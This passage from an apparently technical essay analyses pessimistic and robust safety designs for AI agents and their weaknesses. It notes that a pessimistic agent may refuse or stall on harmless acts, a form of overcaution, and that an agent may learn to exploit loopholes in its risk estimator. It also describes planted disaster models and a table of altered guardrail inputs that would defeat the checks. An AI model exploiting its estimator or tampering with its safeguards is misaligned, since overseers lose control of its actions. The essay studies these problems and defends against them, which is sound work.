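The repetition also distinguishes this design from a contaminated prior, which has one unknown q, fixed before the data arrive. Here q can vary independently across states, acts and moments, so the set is rectangular, and the agent never reverses its plans. Even when R is 1%, the chance that 100 transitions in a row are all uncontaminated is 37%.

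A corrupted share of the agent's starting beliefs does no lasting damage, because the table converges to the same values from any starting point. Corrupted experience can do lasting damage. Suppose an act leads only to states worth 0 in reality, but someone has altered the simulator so that 5% of the time it leads to a state worth 1,000. The average next value is then 50. If R is 5% and the worst state is worth 0, the robust update lowers this average only to 47.5. Deleting the best 5%, as in the insertion problem, would have lowered it to 0.

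In Wang and Zou's main experiments, the corruption was an insertion. They trained agents on two standard test problems, crossing a frozen lake and balancing a pole on a cart. During training, each action had a fixed probability of leading to a random state. When tested without this interference, the robust agents earned much more reward than ordinary ones, especially if there had been more interference in training. This is encouraging, but the worst-case guarantee doesn't explain it. On the lake, most next states are impossible under the true transitions, but every model in the robust set gives all of them some probability, so the true model was outside the set.

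A further test on a simulated taxi fits the theory better. Each action had a fixed probability of leading to the state with the lowest value. The robust agent earned more reward than one trained against a simulated opponent, and its results varied less. Wang and Zou assume throughout that the contamination level R is known, and they leave uncertainty about rewards to later work.

Caution also hurt performance when the training environment was nearly right. *Model-Free Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* tested a robot that collects empty cans, where the probability that a search succeeds is uncertain.

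In this 2023 paper, the robust agents learned to wait when the battery was low, while the ordinary agent kept searching. The ordinary agent earned more than the robust agents when the real success rates were close to those in training, and less when they were very different.

This research continues, but contamination is now one of several types of uncertainty set in use. *Efficient Q-Learning and Actor-Critic Methods for Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that contamination sets need fewer samples than total-variation sets, and *Statistical Convergence of Transformer Encoder-Accelerated Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still builds on Wang and Zou's update. *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses total-variation sets, and *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) uses sets based on relative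 entropy. With total-variation and relative-entropy sets, the penalty depends on the act, so robustness isn't equivalent to using a smaller discount factor.

### Paralysis and planted catastrophes

An agent that guards against every plausible disaster may do almost nothing, as happened with the slot-machine guardrail when α was small. Cohen and Hutter themselves cite a survey that describes experiments from 2003 in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

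They reply that a pessimist can still act on any pattern it is sure enough about. They suggest that a 99% pessimistic agent would often outperform a human mentor, because people overlook many patterns that are at least 99% likely to be real. This is plausible, but the safety theorem needs far more pessimism than that. If the doomed copy has a prior weight of one in a million, the theorem needs β to be at least 99.999999% to guarantee a chance of failure below 1%, and it guarantees nothing at 99%.

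Cohen and Hutter point out that a long period of following the mentor can raise the weight of the true model before the agent acts alone. This helps with w but not with c. If each extra bit of a program's length halves its weight and describing the event takes 20 bits, c is about one in a million however well the agent knows its world. The theorem also applies to harmless events that have never happened before, so the agent avoids them as well as catastrophes.

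An adversary can exploit this caution. The agent always keeps any model with more than 1−β of the posterior, so at the β above, a planted model needs just over one part in 100 million of the posterior to be kept. Its predictions could match the true model's except that it predicts opening a certain valve will end all reward. No evidence would count against it unless someone opened the valve.

The pari-mutuel class doesn't solve this problem, even though it allows an agent to delete probability mass that the corruption added. The worst case for opening the valve keeps the planted disaster and deletes other mass instead. So worst-case reasoning protects an agent well when the corruption makes an action look better than it is, but badly when the corruption makes the action look worse.

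A mentor can help by opening the valve, which refutes the planted model, but a sensible mentor may not want to test a warning about an explosion. In the 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues also suggest a mentor who demonstrates harmless behavior, and they list how to limit overcaution as an open problem.

An outside reviewer who can trace where the agent's data and settings came from would be useful here. If the only evidence of a danger is a file that an unknown person added last week, the reviewer can remove the file. This wouldn't help if the agent's pessimism came from something other than those inputs, since there would be nothing to remove.

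### When the safe default isn't safe

All these designs need a fallback for when they reject an act. In the slot-machine experiment, the episode ended if the guardrail blocked every arm. Ending the episode reduced the agent's reward but never caused harm, so the experiment assumed a safe default.

Suppose instead that the machine with the warning light cools a chemical tank, and leaving it off loses 2 units. With ε at 5%, the lowest expected payoff from running it is still −0.21, but this is better than −2, so the worst-case rule now runs it. A guardrail that blocks any act with more than a 10% chance of harm would stop it, because the probability of "unsafe" may be as high as 30%. The guardrail's test leaves out the loss from keeping the machine off. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) makes the same point about language models, arguing that a guardrail that blocks every unsafe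 output could still create risk through what it withholds.

The guardrail in Bengio and colleagues' 2026 paper is better in this respect, because it compares the harm from answering with the harm from abstaining. If acting has a 30% chance of harm and abstaining a 90% chance, it allows the act. But when it abstains, it may hand over to a "safe fallback policy", which somebody else has to supply. The mentor designs also rely on someone else for a safe option. Ebtekar and Cohen make the modest requirement that a mentor know a safe act, not that he recognize every dangerous one. But no mentor can meet it if every available act is harmful or if he has to answer within a millisecond.

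An outside check on the inputs would help only if an input is wrong, for example if the agent's payoffs assign the default a loss of 0 when its true loss is 2. The check can't provide a safe default if none exists.

### A bound computed from corrupted inputs

The most serious objection is that the system computing the bound is the one whose beliefs are in doubt. An adversary who can't defeat the worst-case rule may be able to change its inputs. In the table, an unsafe machine is certain to do harm, and the three rows about the machine describe its state after the warning light.

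| Input | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| ε, contamination bounds | 5% to 2% | The agent runs the machine |
| β, Cohen and Hutter | 90% to 80% | The agent drops the model in which the machine is unsafe |
| α, Bayesian guardrail | 0.1 to 0.2 | The upper bound on the probability of harm falls from 1 to 0 |
| L, Golden Handcuffs | 1,000 to 10 | The mentor takes over at an 18% chance of permanent disaster, not 0.2% |

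A base prior π0 is harder to protect than these numbers because it has many more places to hide an error. Corruption may also be unintentional. In the 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues ask how to ensure that the agent proposing acts hasn't learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator. Such an agent would look for acts whose harm the guardrail underestimates, even if nobody had tampered with it.

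*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests an extra layer in which one Scientist AI could guard another. This catches errors that the two don't share, such as a random fault in one of them. But if both learned from the same poisoned records, the second will approve the first one's mistake. A larger ε isn't a general solution either, since the agent would have to store and apply that number too.

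An outside check on the inputs addresses this objection better than the others. ε, β, α, L and the payoff scale are just a few numbers, so people can set them, store them where neither the agent nor its training can change them, and confirm before each important decision that the calculation used them. They can also keep records of where the training data came from. People can check π0 itself when it is a list of ten hypotheses with written probabilities, but present methods don't let them check a prior spread over billions of network weights. The check also doesn't stop an honest checker from choosing a bad ε.

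### The cost of computing the worst case

The bounds for a contaminated prior take little computation when the list of hypotheses is short. Cohen and Hutter's agent, however, must compute a posterior over a vast class of programs and then find the best plan against the worst of them. They present it as an ideal that is practical only for very simple classes of models, and hope that good approximations will keep its properties.

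The slot-machine guardrail considered only 1,024 theories, but with 300 features instead of ten there would be about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Bengio and colleagues propose training a neural network to estimate the posterior, and note that finding the set of theories to keep is much harder than estimating the posterior. Approximation also brings back the problem of corrupted inputs, because the bound is too low if the search misses the most worrying theory.

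Some designs avoid computing a Bayesian posterior. Wang and Zou's update needs only the usual table of values and the lowest value in it, though a table is impractical when there are too many states to list. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) is part of a line of work proving guarantees for agents that ask a mentor for help. It criticizes Kosoy's earlier method for requiring a Bayesian posterior, which is intractable without strong assumptions.

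*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) considers guardrails that inspect a program before an agent runs it. It proves that, for any non-trivial danger that depends on what programs do, no algorithm can both block every dangerous program and allow every harmless one, however much computing power it has. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* proves that a guard can perfectly enforce a policy on a language model's outputs only if some algorithm can decide which outputs violate the policy.

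Neither result rules out a guard that blocks every dangerous program and some harmless ones. Cohen and Hutter avoid the difficulty by limiting their theorem to events that a program can recognize in bounded time. An outside check on the inputs doesn't make any of these calculations easier. A guard that can't finish one in time must either allow an act it hasn't checked or fall back on its default.
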